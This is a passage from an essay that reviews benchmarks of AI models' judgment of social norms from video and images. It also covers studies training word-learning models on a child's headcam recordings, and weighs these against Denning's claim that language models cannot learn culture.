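Developers also can't yet forecast robots' progress the way they forecast a language model's loss. *RoboJEPA* (2026) calls scaling laws in robotics largely an open question, because good data on robots interacting with things is scarce. A violinist needs precision most, but *The Curse of Precision* (2026) says developers have mostly used more data to widen the range of situations a robot can handle, and it treats high precision as a largely separate problem.

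Denning's claim about performance is therefore too strong. People communicated a skill to a machine by demonstrating it, although nobody had put the skill into words. But plugging in a charger either succeeds or fails, whereas good violin playing depends partly on what listeners in a musical tradition value, so the experiment gives no reason to expect a robot virtuoso soon.

### Judging manners from video

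*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can judge behaviour they see rather than read about. It uses videos filmed from a participant's point of view, with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about what that person should do next and why. The best model scored 54%, compared with 92% for people. Most of the models' mistakes came from misjudging the norm rather than misperceiving the scene.

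Later models have done better on a related test, but people are still ahead. In *RobotEQ*, Fang, Lian and colleagues (2026) showed models still pictures from a robot's point of view and asked whether various actions would be proper. GPT-5.5 scored 73.9 out of 100 and people scored 89.6, with proper and improper actions given equal weight. Newer releases didn't always score higher, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored 71.5 and the earlier Opus 4.6 scored 73.2.

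Some of the official answers are debatable. GPT-5.5 lost credit for approving when a pharmacy robot ordered a child away from dangerous medicines, because the annotators wanted something gentler, though many parents would shout in that situation. The annotators all had advanced degrees and a background in AI, and those for *EgoNormia* were all American, so the answers reflect the judgment of a narrow group of people.

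Human scores also depend on the form of the test. *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) asked for a suitable action without offering a list of options. Three people's suggestions for 30 clips matched the reference answers with an average score of 0.257 out of 1, while the best models scored between 0.37 and 0.39 in the main test. The low human result shows how much a human score of 92% depends on having four or five options to choose from. It doesn't show that models choose suitable actions better than people do, because the conditions differed and any set of reference answers leaves out many sensible actions.

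Reviewers for *NoRA* often disagreed with *EgoNormia*'s answers too. For a clip of someone mowing a lawn, *EgoNormia*'s answer was to rake up the clippings, while the *NoRA* annotators thought the person should keep mowing.

### Noticing what matters

Some of the models' failures come more from not noticing that a norm applies than from not knowing it. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave three leading models everyday errands in 550 simulated scenes. A model could complete each errand whether or not it followed a norm that the instructions didn't mention, such as waiting in a queue or staying out of a private room. The models' plans completed the errand 67.4% of the time but followed the norm only 24.7% of the time. When the instructions stated the norm, the models followed it 63.8% of the time.

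The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro two other kinds of help. Five general norms retrieved from a large database raised its compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%. A written description of the relevant objects and their positions, which mentioned no norms, raised it to 67.1%. Gemini had apparently already learned many of the norms, but a person had to pick out the facts that made one of them apply.

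This is very close to Dreyfus's problem of relevance. But relevance seems to be partly learnable. Gemini's compliance rose to 50.2% when the hints came instead from a model with only two billion parameters, trained to point out such facts and suggest a norm. The small model had learned from pictures paired with written explanations, so people had again supplied the judgements. No people took the test, so we don't know how many would have washed a used dish without being asked.

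Models can also mistake what is happening for what they should do. *EgoGapBench* (2026) added a fifth option to 543 of *EgoNormia*'s questions. When the added option was a random action from another video, two models scored 57.5% and 62.6%. When it was an action seen in the same video, their scores fell to 42.4% and 32.4%, because they often chose that option.

In live situations, a model also has to judge whether it has seen enough to tell what someone wants. In *AIRIS*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) stopped first-person videos at various moments and showed 45 models only the footage up to that point. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 93.6% on reading cues such as where people were looking or pointing. But when it was still too early to tell what somebody wanted, it guessed anyway 42% of the time.

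No model chose a completely correct reaction, including whether to step in and what exactly to do, more than 14.7% of the time. Several scored exactly 14.4%, and their other results match what a model would get by never stepping in, so the best models at this task were hardly better than one that never did. The study gives no human score for comparison, and people would surely disagree about some of the reactions too.

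### 61 hours of one child's life

These models learned mostly from the internet before they saw any of the test videos, while a child starts with much less. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and three colleagues reported in Science that they had trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head. They paired images from the video with what people were saying at the time. One part of the network converted the images into numbers, and another did the same for the sentences. Training made these numbers more alike for matching pairs and less alike for mismatched ones. After enough pairs, the numbers for "ball" should resemble those for pictures of balls.

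The researchers tested this by giving the model a word and four pictures. It chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on far more pictures and captions from the web, reached only 66.7%, partly because words such as "floor" and "hand" could fit several pictures.

Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the experiment with recordings of three children. On a harder test with 41 words, models trained on each child's recordings scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest-scoring model was trained on recordings of a child whose parents often talked to each other about things that weren't in view. Using about three and a half times as much data from the same child raised accuracy on the original test only from 57% to 63%.

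Better use of the same recordings can also help. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) beat the 2024 model by 2.6 points by having their model pick out objects before connecting them with words. They note that adults' speech in such recordings is sparse and often doesn't match what the child is seeing at the time.

The recordings of all three children leave out most of their lives. According to *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), the cameras ran for one or two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. A child who is awake for twelve hours a day is awake for about 9,500 hours in that time. The 221 hours recorded from the child in the 2024 study are about 2% of that total, and the 61 hours used to train the model are less than 1%.

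The model also received still images and written transcripts, with no tone of voice, taste or touch. It learned which pictures go with the word "ball", but that is far from learning social rules, such as not throwing a ball at your grandmother. Unlike the child, it couldn't throw the ball, see how her grandmother reacted and try something else.

Vong and Lake hope that future models will learn from actions and social interaction. The World Economic Forum's *When AI gets a body* similarly suggests that robots could learn from smiles, frowns and people stepping away. It points out that young chimpanzees take years to learn to crack nuts because adults don't actively teach them, while human adults teach children all the time. This is only a proposal, but more video alone would not provide the feedback and teaching it describes.

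Researchers could test whether a robot learns more by acting than by watching. One robot would greet visitors at a reception desk and learn from their reactions. An identical robot would train on the first one's recordings, including those reactions. If both then behaved equally well with new visitors, the body would have mattered mainly as a source of data. If the first robot did better, part of the benefit would have come from trying things and seeing where its own habits failed.

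### Refutation or change of subject?

Suppose a household robot learned *taarof* from cameras, demonstrations and years of correction by an Iranian family. Denning could say that this wouldn't show that larger language models can learn culture, because the robot would have needed a different kind of experience and not just a larger network. Its success might support him, as evidence that text was not enough. The results from the simulated kitchens fit this reading, since more demonstrations helped but enlarging the network, to as many as 32 billion parameters, did not.

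One could also say that the robot refuted him, because the representation problem, his reason for the sentence, applies to all data, not just text. If he is right about it, recordings of people's movements should be as useless as books, yet the charger robot learned from them. The robot also relied on a general-purpose model that Yu and colleagues had not retrained. They cite studies in which another general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, controlled a robot directly and improved through physical feedback without any change to its parameters, though each decision was slow and costly.

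The first reading is fairer to Denning's sentence, while the second is fairer to the argument behind it. He can defend the sentence by limiting it to models that learn only from text, but then it would no longer apply to the systems he names, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which already accept pictures and speech.
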